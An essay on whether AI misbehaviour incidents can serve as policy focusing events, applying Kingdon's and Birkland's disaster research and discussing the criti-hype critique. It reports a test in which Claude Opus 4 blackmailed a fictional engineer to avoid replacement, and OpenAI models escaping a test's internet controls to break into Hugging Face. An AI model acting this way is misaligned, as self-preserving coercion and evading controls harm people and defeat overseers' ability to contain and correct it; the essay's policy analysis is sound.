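# Whether AI Misbehaviour Incidents Can Serve as Policy Focusing Events

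## What a focusing event is, and what counts as an AI misbehaviour incident

A focusing event is a sudden, uncommon and harmful event that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time, and that raises a problem on the government's agenda. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term in 1984. Thomas Birkland, who studies the politics of disasters, gave it a narrower and more testable meaning in the 1990s. People who worry about artificial intelligence are interested in the idea because a bad enough incident might prompt governments to act where expert reports and open letters have not. Whether an AI system's misbehaviour can do this is disputed.

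Two cases show how wide the range of incidents is. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic described a test of its new model, Claude Opus 4. Testers gave the model emails from a made-up company, implying that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement, who was also fictional, was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that the model often resorted to blackmail. According to Anthropic's safety document, as quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, it did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and as sharing Claude's values.

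OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models got out of an internal cybersecurity test in July 2026 and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to download. In both this case and the previous case, an AI system did something its makers did not want, but only this one looks much like an oil spill.

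### How a problem reaches the agenda

The policy agenda is the list of problems that officials are seriously attending to at a given time, a definition that the textbook chapter *Agendas and Agenda Setting* takes from Kingdon. The list is always far shorter than the list of all the problems that exist, and Kingdon wanted to know how problems get onto it.

Kingdon's answer, which Signé (2026) summarises for present-day officials in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, is that three streams run through the political system at once. The problem stream holds the conditions that compete for officials' attention. The policy stream holds the proposed bills, standards and schemes that experts and lobbyists work on, often for years before anybody in power asks for them. The politics stream consists of who holds office, what interest groups want and what officials take the national mood to be.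 Each stream develops largely independently of the others. Kingdon borrowed this idea from an older "garbage can" model of how organisations decide, in which people look for problems to fit their existing solutions about as often as they look for solutions to their problems.

A policy window opens briefly when the streams meet, and somebody usually has to join them. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They spend time and money persuading officials that their proposal solves the problem in the news. For example, Congress passed the USA Patriot Act within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Birkland (2019) notes in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* that the American right may already have wanted most of its provisions.

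So an incident supplies at most one of the three streams. If no workable proposal is ready, or the people in office oppose it, the window can close without any change in policy. AI complicates this further because large technology companies work in all three streams. Signé cites research that calls them "super policy entrepreneurs", able to promote some problems over others, present their own products as the remedy and pay for lobbying. The company whose system misbehaved may therefore strongly influence how officials understand what happened.

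Scholars have used this framework so widely that its terms have become loose. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, count more than 30,000 citations of Kingdon's book and quote an earlier review, which found that scholars use the framework's terms without agreeing on their definitions.

### Birkland's definition

Kingdon used "focusing event" for three things: a crisis or disaster, a powerful symbol that catches on, and a policymaker's personal experience. His example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to represent the rising cost of high-technology medicine. Birkland would limit the term to crises and disasters, since only they happen at a particular time and place. The blackmail test fits Kingdon's idea of a symbol better than it fits Birkland's idea of an event. Kingdon also thought that symbols mostly reinforce what people already vaguely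 sense, so a story about a scheming chatbot would be most effective among people who were already uneasy.

Birkland's 1997 book defines a potential focusing event as sudden and relatively rare (quoted in full in *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021). The event does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, and that harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or "community of interest". Policymakers and the public learn of it virtually simultaneously. AI incidents meet some of these criteria more easily than others.

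Sudden events produce what the economist Anthony Downs called "alarmed discovery", when many people realise together that they have a problem. Officials learn of slower problems through indicators such as unemployment figures, crime rates and counts of the sick. DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 reached officials in this slower way because it unfolded over weeks and months and experts had long expected a pandemic. They acknowledge that the distinction is not sharp. The 2009 swine flu and the 2014 Ebola epidemic spread fast enough to affect governments much as a sudden shock would. For AI, a rising yearly total in an incident database is an indicator, while a break-in that leads the news overnight is an event.

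The suddenness of an event also lets those responsible say that nobody could have seen it coming, and so blame bad luck rather than negligence. An AI company that has already published tests showing similar behaviour will find this hard to say.

Rarity matters because experts learn little from one more accident in a field where accidents are routine. But an event can also be too rare. Kingdon observed that people may dismiss a single disaster as a fluke but see two close together as a trend. All the transport specialists who brought up air accidents in his interviews did so in 1979, after two dramatic crashes within months. Later work on floods, which DeLeo and colleagues cite, likewise found that accumulated experience opens policy windows, while one-off events tend not to. The events most likely to focus policy attention are probably rare enough to cause alarm but frequent enough to be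 hard to dismiss.

A focusing event must also involve harm, actual or suggested. Suggested harm matters most for AI because it includes near misses. A break-in at a software company injures nobody, and it is alarming largely because of what a stronger AI system might do. In AI safety, a harmful but survivable event that is expected to convince people of a larger danger is called a warning shot. But suggested harm is easier to dispute than actual harm. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which by all accounts killed no one, the industry told Congress that the accident showed its safety systems working.

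The harm also has to be concentrated in a particular place. Kingdon's example was that an aeroplane crash draws far more attention than car accidents scattered across a country, although flying is safer. Birkland allows that the "place" may be an organisation rather than a geographic location. Wrong or harmful answers spread across millions of chatbot users are like the car accidents. Hugging Face, by contrast, is a single, identifiable victim, and everyone who stores models there forms a community with an interest in its security.

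The last feature, simultaneous knowledge, is the one that company-run tests most clearly lack. When officials and the public learn of a disaster together, people who would prefer to keep the matter among specialists lose their head start. Birkland adds that the major players do not control a focusing event and cannot plan it for advantage as they could plan a rally. Anthropic designed and ran the blackmail test, then released the result in its own safety report on a new product. OpenAI also made the first public statement about its models' part in the Hugging Face attack, on 21 July 2026, and Fatimah (2026) reported it for the German broadcaster DW the next day in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. OpenAI controlled some of how the attack became public, but it had not planned the attack.

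### Why "potential"

Birkland says "potential" focusing event because nobody can tell at the time how much attention an event will focus. He writes that his theory is "entirely retrodictive", meaning that it explains effects after they have appeared. He looked for these effects in the two years after an event, and related the growth of the agenda to deaths, the value of damaged property and how many people the event might reasonably affect. He now considers this approach incomplete because he measured how much people talked but paid little attention to what they said.

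By that two-year standard, any verdict on the July 2026 attack is provisional until the summer of 2028.

Some events also have every listed feature and change nothing. As the encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* puts it, "not every event works as a focusing event". COVID-19, by contrast, failed the definition on DeLeo and colleagues' reading, but they found that it had a profound effect on politicians and the press. They measured this effect by mentions in the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times*. An AI incident that lacks some of Birkland's features might therefore still matter a good deal, and the features are best treated as making an effect more likely.

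### What counts as an AI misbehaviour incident

An AI misbehaviour incident is an event in which an AI system, in real use or in a test, acts against the intentions of its developer or user and causes or nearly causes harm. In a staged test, "nearly" means that the act would have caused harm in a real setting.

This leaves out misuse. If a fraudster has a chatbot write convincing emails to pensioners, the system has done what its user wanted and the fraudster caused the harm. The boundary is less clear when someone tricks a model into bypassing its safeguards, because the developer did not intend the result. But a person is still directing the model, so the case counts as misuse. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included both misbehaviour, in the blackmail, and vulnerability to misuse. Fortune noted that early versions of the model had complied with dangerous requests when given harmful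 instructions, a weakness the company later reduced.

A capability announcement is also not an incident. When a company reports that its model can find security holes in software, nothing has gone wrong. But incidents and capability claims are often reported together, because a system has to be capable to misbehave impressively. OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face attack mainly to "a highly capable, internal-only research model", both admitting its model's role and boasting about its ability. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a technology seller's inflated claims and turns them into alarms.

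People can disagree about whether a system acted against anyone's intentions. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity specialist Alan Woodward, who said that OpenAI's agent had not run amok: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." He said it did so by cheating. OpenAI described the same conduct as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. These accounts are closer than they sound, because Woodward is denying rebellion or malice, and the definition requires neither. The definition is met if an agent uses means its developer had tried to block, and OpenAI had set up controls to keep the models off the internet.

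Official definitions disagree most about whether to count harm that has not happened. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ones. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes "an alleged harm or near harm event", and the AIAAIC Repository, a similar collection, also includes events that could cause harm. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, counts only events that lead to actual injury, disruption, breaches of rights or damage. The European Union's AI Act also requires actual harm in its definition of the "serious incidents" that companies must report.

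California's law on the most advanced models, SB 53, comes closest to treating misbehaviour itself as an incident. Three of its four kinds of "critical safety incident" involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has begun to do harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception in an evaluation designed to draw it out does not count.

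The blackmail test would thus fall outside the European, Californian and OECD definitions. The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify because it began in an evaluation but ended with damage to an outsider. The evaluation was also meant to measure hacking, not to provoke deceit. Sorting incidents into "real" and "test" therefore requires a middle category for behaviour that begins in a test and has effects outside it. This distinction matters politically because people who doubt the danger can always respond to a staged test by saying that the testers designed the scenario. That objection is much weaker when a third party has had to clean up its servers.

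### Attention, investigation, commitment, law

An incident can matter in four separate ways, so asking only whether it mattered is too vague. Attention means news coverage, public concern and mentions by politicians. An investigation is an organised attempt, by a government or the company, to establish what happened and why. A voluntary commitment is a promise by one or more companies that no court or regulator can enforce. Binding law is a statute or regulation with penalties.

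Political scientists have good reason to distinguish getting an issue onto the agenda from getting a measure adopted. Signé describes a body of work which holds that the streams must meet again, in a second "decision window" with its own bargaining and vetoes, before a proposal becomes law. School shootings in the United States, for example, repeatedly attract attention but seldom lead to policy change.

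One study that Signé reviews found that public discussion of AI on social media leads members of Congress to take up the subject, but only when the discussion is about economics, not ethics. If that holds for incidents too, Congress may be more likely to respond to incidents that cause financial losses than to those that raise only ethical concerns.

Investigations differ in who commissions them. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI engaged the security firm CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models had done, and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved, according to an update to the company's first statement (OpenAI, 2026). Outsiders investigating at a company's request can learn a great deal, but they cannot compel witnesses as some public inquiries can.

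The four outcomes need not come in order, either. The Patriot Act was already law when Congress and the president set up the commission to investigate the September 11 attacks, more than a year after the attacks. A new law also doesn't prove that anyone has learned from the event. DeLeo and colleagues point out that many of the policies governments adopt after disasters simply give existing programmes more money, without much thought about whether those programmes had worked.

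## What Birkland found about disasters and the policy agenda

Much of what political scientists know about focusing events comes from Birkland's comparison of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, published in a book, *After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997), and an article, *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998). Earlier scholars had often mentioned that disasters influence the agenda, but few had systematically examined how. Birkland also had a personal reason to study the subject, as he grew up in Alaska and knew many people who worked on the clean-up after the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, according to an article published by the university where he then taught (Reda, *Birkland Book Shows the Potential for Turning Disaster into Good Public Policy*).

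### How he compared the disasters

Comparing different types of disaster can test whether sudden harm is enough to move governments. If it were, an earthquake and a hurricane that did equal damage would have much the same political effect. The events in Birkland's book include Hurricane Camille in 1969, the San Fernando earthquake in California in 1971, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, and both Hurricane Hugo and the *Exxon Valdez* spill in 1989.

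Birkland measured the press's agenda by news coverage and Congress's agenda by what witnesses said at hearings. Testimony is a useful measure because committees choose hearing topics and witnesses, so more testimony means that legislators have chosen to spend time on a problem. Transcripts also show who spoke and what they wanted, which a count of headlines does not.

He then asked which features of an event go with a larger rise in attention. Birkland (2005), in the lecture *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, lists five: media coverage, the damage and deaths, the scope of the disaster, the number of voices that join the discussion, and the tone of what those voices say about existing policy. He calls this the "political model", which fits because three of the five (media coverage, the number of voices and their tone) describe how people react to the disaster.

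The model fitted earthquakes better than hurricanes, and tone mattered more for earthquakes. Birkland attributes this to earthquakes being more political. People argue about what the government should have done before an earthquake happened, whereas after a hurricane they mostly agree that the victims need help, which leaves little to keep the discussion going.

Birkland was also surprised to find that events affecting many people do not put more pressure on elected officials than events affecting few, in a passage that Reda quotes from the book. A likely reason is that officials respond to the people who turn up, and a large number of scattered victims may send nobody to Washington while a small trade association sends several people every week.

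Most focusing events also change the dominant issues on their field's agenda, Birkland reports in the 1998 article. His lecture gives an example from the hearings. Witnesses talked mainly about disaster relief when they discussed a particular earthquake, but mainly about the national programme for reducing earthquake damage when they discussed earthquakes in general. Hurricane witnesses talked mainly about relief in either case. So a disaster can raise attention to a hazard while drawing discussion away from how to prevent the next disaster.

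### Why earthquakes changed more laws than hurricanes

Birkland's main claim is that the effect of an event depends heavily on the policy community, the organised groups, officials and experts who already work on the problem. The best evidence for this is the contrast between earthquakes and hurricanes. In the hurricane field he found "no discernible advocacy coalition" (a set of groups and officials who share beliefs about a problem and push together for the same policies). Without one, Congress simply paid out money after each storm.

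Earthquakes had such a community, and it took most of a century to build. After the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, local boosters played down the danger, but scientists founded the Seismological Society of America that year. The Long Beach earthquake of 1933 damaged schools in the Los Angeles area, and California passed the Field Act, which required safer school buildings. Structural engineering then became its own discipline, helped partly by research on how buildings withstand nuclear blasts. The Alaska earthquake of 1964 led to a very large study by the National Academy of Sciences and the first ideas for a national policy. After the San Fernando earthquake of 1971, California passed laws on fault mapping, hospital safety and instruments to record strong shaking, and in 1975 it created a Seismic Safety Commission.

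Congress then passed the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Act in 1977. By that time the scientists had a powerful ally in Frank Press, the geophysicist who was President Carter's science adviser. Congress did not create an equivalent programme for windstorms until 2004, in the law that renewed the earthquake programme, although hurricanes had hit the Gulf and Atlantic coasts throughout those 27 years.

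Seismologists and engineers did several things for earthquake policy that nobody did for hurricane policy. They had research and draft standards ready when an earthquake struck, so they could offer legislators specific proposals. They could explain a collapsed hospital as a failure of the building code, which a legislature can fix, rather than as bad luck. They also kept talking about earthquakes when there had not been one recently.

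That last habit is visible in the press. For his later book *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland sorted *New York Times* stories from January 1990 to October 2002 by subject and by whether they concerned an actual event.

| *New York Times* stories, 1990–2002 | Hurricanes | Earthquakes |
|---|---|---|
| All stories | 376 | 345 |
| Stories not tied to any event | 13 | 210 |
| Event stories that discuss science | 4% | 19% |
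| Event stories that discuss reducing future damage | 4% | 16% |

Nearly all the hurricane stories concerned a storm that was approaching or had just struck. About three fifths of the earthquake stories were not about an actual earthquake. They discussed the possibility of a bigger one or mentioned the danger in passing, for instance in reports on where to put a nuclear power plant. After an actual earthquake, reporters were also about four times as likely to write about limiting the damage from future ones.

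Birkland points out in his lecture that earthquakes and hurricanes also differ in ways other than their policy communities. People dread earthquakes more because they come without warning, whereas a hurricane leaves time to board up the windows and leave. Large earthquakes have repeatedly hit one state, while big hurricanes are few and their effects are scattered. Builders can make a structure resist shaking, but much hurricane protection means telling people not to build near the sea, which is unpopular. Any of these differences might account for part of the gap in lawmaking. The earthquake policy community is also partly a product of earthquakes, since the 1906 earthquake prompted seismologists to organise.

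Hurricane Andrew, which devastated the area south of Miami in 1992, is a partial exception. Birkland calls it the only hurricane he knows of that influenced state policy as much as the big earthquakes did. The storm exposed shoddy construction, poor enforcement of the building code and insurers who could not cover losses that large. Florida strengthened the code and its enforcement, set up a catastrophe fund and later began spending $10 million a year on reducing losses. A sufficiently destructive event can apparently make up for the lack of an organised community, but Florida had gone a long time without such an event.

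None of these changes needed a mass movement. Birkland describes natural disaster policy as a "policy without publics", in which technical experts push for change because ordinary people rarely organise around a danger that has not yet affected them.

### Expanding an issue and containing it

An event brings out opponents as well as supporters when people have something to lose from new rules. The 1998 article finds that focusing events can lead interest groups to mobilise, and that these groups often try to expand or contain the issue. They expand it by persuading more people that the event concerns them and exposes a general failure. They contain it by keeping the matter among specialists or by explaining the event so narrowly that no policy change seems necessary.

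An industry has reason to contain an issue because more attention usually brings more negative attention. It may benefit when only a few officials and engineers take an interest in its regulation. Once reporters and members of Congress look at that regulation for the first time, some of them will dislike what they find.

Companies contain an issue chiefly through the story they tell about its cause. Birkland compares three cases from his work with Nath. The explanations offered for the *Exxon Valdez* spill included an act of God, a drunken captain and government interference. When contaminated meat made customers of the Jack in the Box hamburger chain ill, the company blamed its suppliers. ValuJet, a low-cost airline, blamed a contractor after one of its planes crashed in the Florida Everglades in 1996. Each explanation puts the cause at the edge of the company or outside it.

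Birkland also records that many groups mobilised after the oil spill, some over the hamburgers and few after the air crash, and he notes that ValuJet had few allies. An accident at a small, unpopular company may therefore cause less political conflict than one at a large company with allies, even though the large company is better able to defend itself.

Groups can also stop an event from leading to law by talking about it more. Where opinion is already bitterly divided, advocates flood the debate with their own account of the problem and its solution to crowd out other accounts. DeLeo and colleagues say this is why school shootings in the United States take up so much of the agenda and change so little. The amount of discussion after an event is therefore a poor guide to its effect on policy.

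### The Exxon Valdez spill

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about eleven million gallons of crude oil. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. The Act substantially changed how the United States prevents and responds to oil spills, and it ended what the publisher's summary of *After Disaster* calls a fourteen-year logjam.

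Congress had proposals throughout those fourteen years. Much of the argument was about liability, particularly whether a federal law should override stricter state laws on who pays for a spill and how much. Shipping and oil companies preferred one national rule, while coastal states wanted to keep their own. Few other people cared about the outcome, so the dispute could continue more or less indefinitely.

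The spill made the issue harder to contain. Television viewers saw oiled birds and blackened beaches and could recognise the damage without an expert. The harm fell on a particular place and on people with an obvious grievance, such as fishermen. Nobody could plausibly deny that something serious had happened, so the defensive stories were all about who was to blame. Blaming the captain was probably the most useful of these for the industry, because a reckless captain can be sacked without new legislation. It did not work, partly because it did not explain why one person's error could do so much damage.

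In Kingdon's terms, the spill added to the problem stream when the policy stream already held draft laws. Without those drafts, Congress might well have responded as it did to hurricanes, by paying for the clean-up. The drafts, in turn, might have waited another fourteen years if the spill had not happened. The case is therefore good evidence that an event can break a deadlock, but it offers little evidence that an event can create a policy from nothing.

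### Three Mile Island

Ten years earlier, in March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partially melted down in the most serious accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power. The accident attracted enormous attention but had what Birkland's publisher calls "less concrete results".

After the accident at Three Mile Island, President Carter appointed a commission to investigate, the federal regulator tightened its requirements for operator training and emergency planning, and the nuclear industry founded an institute to inspect its own plants. But Congress passed no law that settled the future of nuclear power the way the Oil Pollution Act settled the law on spills. In the terms used above for AI incidents, Three Mile Island led to attention, a thorough investigation, a voluntary commitment and changes in regulation, but no landmark statute.

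Birkland gives two reasons. The first is that the accident's effects were intangible. There was no blackened beach, and people feared radiation they could not see and an explosion that had not happened. The second is that experts had to explain how close the reactor had come to disaster, and they disagreed. The industry presented the accident as a success for its safety systems, while opponents presented it as a near catastrophe, and both could point to the same facts.

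Nuclear politics was also polarised before the accident, as anti-nuclear groups and the industry had been arguing for years. An accident in such a field brings in few newcomers and changes few minds, because most people who follow the subject already have an opinion and interpret the news to fit it. After the oil spill, by contrast, advocates could recruit many people who had never had an opinion on tanker law.

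We cannot tell from these two cases whether invisibility or polarisation mattered more, since Three Mile Island was both harder to see and more bitterly contested than the spill. Bird flu helps a little. In the mid-2000s the H5N1 strain infected no more than about 120 people a year worldwide, and officials worried that the virus might later spread easily between humans. That danger was as invisible to most Americans as a near meltdown. Yet according to DeLeo and colleagues, it led policymakers to revisit how the government manages health emergencies and the laws on liability for making vaccines. Bird flu was not very polarising, since almost everyone wanted to avoid a pandemic. This one case suggests, but cannot establish, that polarisation does more than invisibility to stop an event from producing law, and that people can act on a danger they cannot see if nobody influential denies it.

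### Do governments learn anything?

In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland turned from whether disasters change the agenda to whether anyone learns from them. The book covers the September 11 attacks, aviation security, earthquakes and hurricanes. Policy scholars distinguish two main kinds of learning. Instrumental learning is finding out that a particular policy tool works badly and adjusting it. Social learning is a deeper change in how people understand the problem and its causes.

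In the natural disaster chapter, Birkland notes that the best time to make a town safer is while rebuilding it. But that is when residents have the least patience for the subject, because they want their houses back. Politicians gain far more from quick and generous relief than from spending the same money to limit damage from the next disaster. Between 1988 and mid-1996, spending under the main federal programme for reducing future damage came to less than 2% of general disaster relief. That programme also paid out only after a disaster, although experts thought the work should come first. Birkland cites an estimate that every dollar spent on such work returns four dollars in benefits.

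Project Impact shows how easily a government can drop a promising programme that no law requires. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates American disaster relief, started it in 1997 to help local businesses and officials prepare for disasters together. Seattle took part, and supporters credited the project when the city suffered relatively little damage in a 2001 earthquake. The Bush administration called the project ineffective and ended it that same year. The project was too new for firm evidence either way, the agency's director had started it without a mandate from Congress, and few local champions defended it. An attempt in Congress to restore $25 million in funding failed.

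September 11, by contrast, changed a great deal, but the lessons drawn from it were doubtful. Birkland observes in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* that the attacks supplied little new information about the risk of terrorism, which specialists had been discussing for years, but changed how the public perceived it. Under pressure to do something, Congress created the Department of Homeland Security and put FEMA into it.

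Birkland argues that the September 11 attacks gave no reason to move FEMA into the new Department of Homeland Security. The emergency response in New York and at the Pentagon had been reasonably well organised for the scale of the attacks. The failures lay in intelligence and immigration control, among other places, but the FBI and the CIA stayed outside the department while FEMA, which was politically weaker, was moved into it. Defence contractors recast their existing business as homeland security. The government's attention moved away from natural hazards, and four years later Hurricane Katrina overwhelmed New Orleans. Birkland allows that Katrina might have overwhelmed even the better-run FEMA of the 1990s, but he objects that the attacks led to the reorganisation of a part of government that had performed well.

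### Crises that last

The disasters in Birkland's early work end within days, and the politics follows. DeLeo, Taylor, Crow and Birkland studied harm that continues for months or years, using COVID-19 as their case. The pandemic did not meet most of Birkland's definition of a focusing event, but it still dominated the policy agenda, and they tried to measure by how much.

DeLeo and colleagues counted the *New York Times* stories and *Congressional Record* entries that mentioned any of five diseases in each quarter from 1995 to the third quarter of 2020. They used regression, a statistical method for estimating how much one quantity changes with another, to relate these counts to the numbers of people infected. A typical large rise in COVID-19 cases, about 1.7 million in a quarter, was associated with almost 70% more entries in the *Record* and more than 300% more stories in the *Times*. They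 warn that the estimates rest on only nine months of the pandemic.

Among smaller outbreaks, the corresponding rise for SARS, the respiratory disease that spread in 2003, was about 685 cases, and it was associated with 16% more entries in the *Record*. For bird flu, a rise of about eight cases was associated with 32% more. The 2014 Ebola epidemic increased press coverage but had no statistically clear effect on Congress. The number of sick people evidently matters much less than which disease they have and what officials think might happen next. This agrees with Birkland's earlier finding that events affecting more people do not put more pressure on officials.

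Congress responded to COVID-19 unusually fast, passing eleven laws between March and August 2020. The first, worth $8.3 billion, became law two days after its introduction, and a later one provided $2 trillion. Nearly all of the legislation was relief. In June, Congress changed the rules of a loan programme after small businesses complained, which is a clear case of instrumental learning. None of the eleven laws aimed to prevent another pandemic, because legislators are too busy during a crisis to ask why it happened.

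The paper therefore sorts crises by how quickly evidence of harm accumulates and how long the effects last. When evidence builds quickly and the effects soon end, as with SARS and most natural disasters, the crisis gets a burst of attention but leads to little learning. When evidence builds slowly over years, as with bird flu, officials have time to prepare. In the small Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s, evidence built slowly and the effects were brief, and the outbreaks went almost unnoticed in Washington. With COVID-19, evidence built quickly and the effects lasted. DeLeo and colleagues find that a crisis of this type can open several policy windows in different areas over its course.

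A long crisis can also turn an indicator into an event. According to the paper, people stopped following individual COVID-19 cases and began to react to milestones such as the hundred-thousandth death, until they saw the steadily rising number as a single event.

### How far the evidence reaches

Almost all of this research concerns the United States, where bills are unusually easy to block in Congress and states can act on their own. A fourteen-year deadlock is less likely where one party controls the government and can pass a bill. In such a country, an event might matter more for bringing a subject to the prime minister's attention than for breaking a deadlock. The measures are also American, and the *New York Times* was a better guide to what Americans were reading in 1990 than it is now.

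The disasters Birkland studied are also mostly physical. Anyone with a camera can document an oil spill, and seismologists can measure an earthquake without help from the owners of collapsed buildings. The evidence about an AI incident is mainly in the records of the company whose system misbehaved, so expanding an AI issue may be harder for outsiders than expanding the oil spill issue was for environmental groups in Alaska.

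A more general weakness is that scholars tend to study events that became famous. Birkland's word "potential" partly guards against this, because it requires him to count events that led nowhere. But his argument rests mainly on well-known cases, and his conclusion about nuclear power relies heavily on one accident, because the United States has had only one on that scale. His table of earthquake laws has the same problem. It matches each law with the earthquake behind it, and the 1977 Act with several, including one in Alaska thirteen years earlier, but it leaves out earthquakes that no law followed. A historian who allows a gap of thirteen years could find an event for almost any law.

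So the findings are firmer as a list of conditions that help or hinder than as a way to forecast a particular case.

### What to expect of AI incidents

If AI incidents follow the pattern Birkland found in disasters, the number of users affected should be a poor predictor of the political response. A chatbot fault that inconveniences fifty million people might prompt less political action than a break-in at one company, if that company belongs to an organised field such as computer security, whose members have conferences, professional bodies and allies in government.

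Visible damage to an outsider should make an incident a stronger focusing event than a frightening implication would. The blackmail test that Anthropic published in 2025 therefore belongs well below Three Mile Island, because the engineer and the affair were invented. The Hugging Face attack ranks higher than the test because it had a real victim, but there was little to photograph, and people were alarmed mainly by what a more capable system might do next. Like the reactor accident, it can be read as showing either that the danger is real or that somebody noticed and stopped it. Such an event would probably lead to investigations, promises by companies and perhaps some tightening by regulators, but a major new statute is less likely.

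The exception would be when a bill is already waiting. The oil spill and September 11 both suggest that a law passed soon after an incident will consist largely of what its sponsors wanted beforehand. This is fairly easy to check by comparing the law with earlier bills and proposals. September 11 also suggests that those provisions may have little to do with what went wrong.

It is harder to say how AI compares with the four fields Birkland studied. As with earthquakes, a community of researchers studies the danger and keeps discussing it between incidents. But AI researchers and companies disagree in public about whether loss of control over AI systems is a serious risk at all, while seismologists agree that earthquakes are real. In this respect AI is much more like nuclear power. If the nuclear comparison is the better one, each new incident will mainly reinforce what each side already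 believes. The earthquake comparison is more hopeful for those who want regulation. It suggests that incidents will lead to a series of modest rules over several decades, and that a state with many experts will act before the national government does, as California did with its schools 44 years before Congress passed its earthquake act.

When their systems misbehave, companies will probably offer a narrow cause, much as earlier disasters were blamed on a drunken captain or a careless contractor. They may point to a badly configured test, a user's reckless instruction or a flaw in a supplier's software. Some of these explanations will be true. The political effect of an incident will depend on whether anyone outside the company is in a position to argue that the cause was wider, and has enough evidence to do so.

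Most early spending after an AI incident will probably go on cleanup. Like disaster relief, patching the software that an AI system exploited is urgent and uncontroversial, but it doesn't address how developers train and test their models. Voluntary programmes set up in the same period may be useful but short-lived. Project Impact lasted only about four years before a new administration ended it.

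Repeated incidents might affect policy differently from a single large one. If they come quickly and the harm continues, the crisis will look more like COVID-19, with several policy windows opening in turn and governments responding to whichever is most pressing. The number of incidents recorded in a database could then become a focusing event when it passes some round number.

Evidence against this account would include a strict law passed, with no earlier draft, because of a laboratory test that harmed nobody. It would also include a visible AI disaster that hit an identifiable group but led to no policy change, even though a bill was ready and an organised community supported it. Slow effects will be harder to judge. Congress passed its earthquake act six years after the San Fernando earthquake, and an AI law passed in 2032 could be partly a result of the incidents of summer 2026, though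 by then its supporters would have plenty of other incidents to cite.

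## The criti-hype argument

Some critics of the AI industry think that AI companies have an incentive to exaggerate their systems' misbehaviour, because a story about a dangerously clever machine also advertises the machine. The owner of a grounded tanker or an overheated reactor, by contrast, has every reason to play down the accident. The critics' argument descends from *You're Doing It Wrong*, a 2021 essay by Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech that introduced the word "criti-hype".

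### What Vinsel objects to

Vinsel's criti-hype argument is about critics of technology. Belshaw quotes the central passage in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*. Entrepreneurs and their press offices promise that self-driving cars, blockchain or AI will soon transform society. Some critics accept that the transformation is coming and say only that it will be terrible. Vinsel compares this to taking startups' press releases and covering them with "hellscapes". He also accuses academics. Since at least the 1990s, university researchers have won grants to study the ethics of successive emerging technologies, and he says many of them repeated or even exaggerated the promoters' claims. A study of a technology's risks is easier to fund if funders expect the technology to change everything.

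Two of Vinsel's examples are about social media. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), the business scholar Shoshana Zuboff argued that Google and Facebook collect data on people's behaviour to predict it and, increasingly, to steer it. In the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma* (2020), former employees of such companies, including Tristan Harris, describe feeds designed to hold users' attention and change their behaviour. Both works assume that the steering works. Vinsel objects that this belief comes largely from the companies, which use it to sell advertising. In *The postman always rings twice*, Horning summarises him as saying that such critics echo the industry's "own dubious claims about its marketing effectiveness".

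On this view, there is no independent evidence that targeted advertising changes minds on anything like the scale that its sellers claim. The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow made this point in 2022, after Barack Obama blamed algorithms for the spread of conspiracy theories. In Pluralistic's *Don't believe Obama's Big Tech criti-hype*, Doctorow writes that Procter & Gamble stopped spending $100 million a year on online advertising and saw no drop in sales. He also describes an experiment in which Facebook tried to get 61 million users to vote in an American election, without asking their permission to include them. About 280,000 people voted who would otherwise have stayed at home, which is less than half of one per cent of those enrolled, or about four extra votes in an average precinct. Doctorow concedes that 280,000 votes in a single state could have decided several recent elections,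 but these were spread over the whole country.

Doctorow thinks the companies are good at finding people, not at persuading them. In an interview on the podcast Machines Like Us, he gave the example of showing advertisements for cheerleading uniforms to cheerleaders, which is efficient but is not mind control. He says the real problem is monopoly. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2020) disagreed in part, arguing in *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* that surveillance and monopoly both do damage, and that Zuboff is right about what makes surveillance wrong. His reply shows a limit of the criti-hype argument, because a company's spying can do harm even if its advertising works badly.

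Vinsel also worries that the inflated danger distracts from other problems. The historian David Brock calls such fears "wishful worries", meaning problems that it would almost be nice to have. Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, contrasts them with the "actual agonies" that existing technology causes.

In April 2024 Vinsel published a second essay, on how critics choose their subjects. According to the education researcher Neil Selwyn, in *Start Where the Pain Is* (Critical Studies of Education & Technology), Vinsel accuses progressive academics of condemning injustice in general while studying gadgets that barely exist. A new product launch brings them ideas, citations, book contracts and grants. Selwyn admits to the temptation in his own field, where it is easy to attack emotion-detecting cameras and brain-wave headbands in classrooms without checking whether schools use them, and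 hardly any do.

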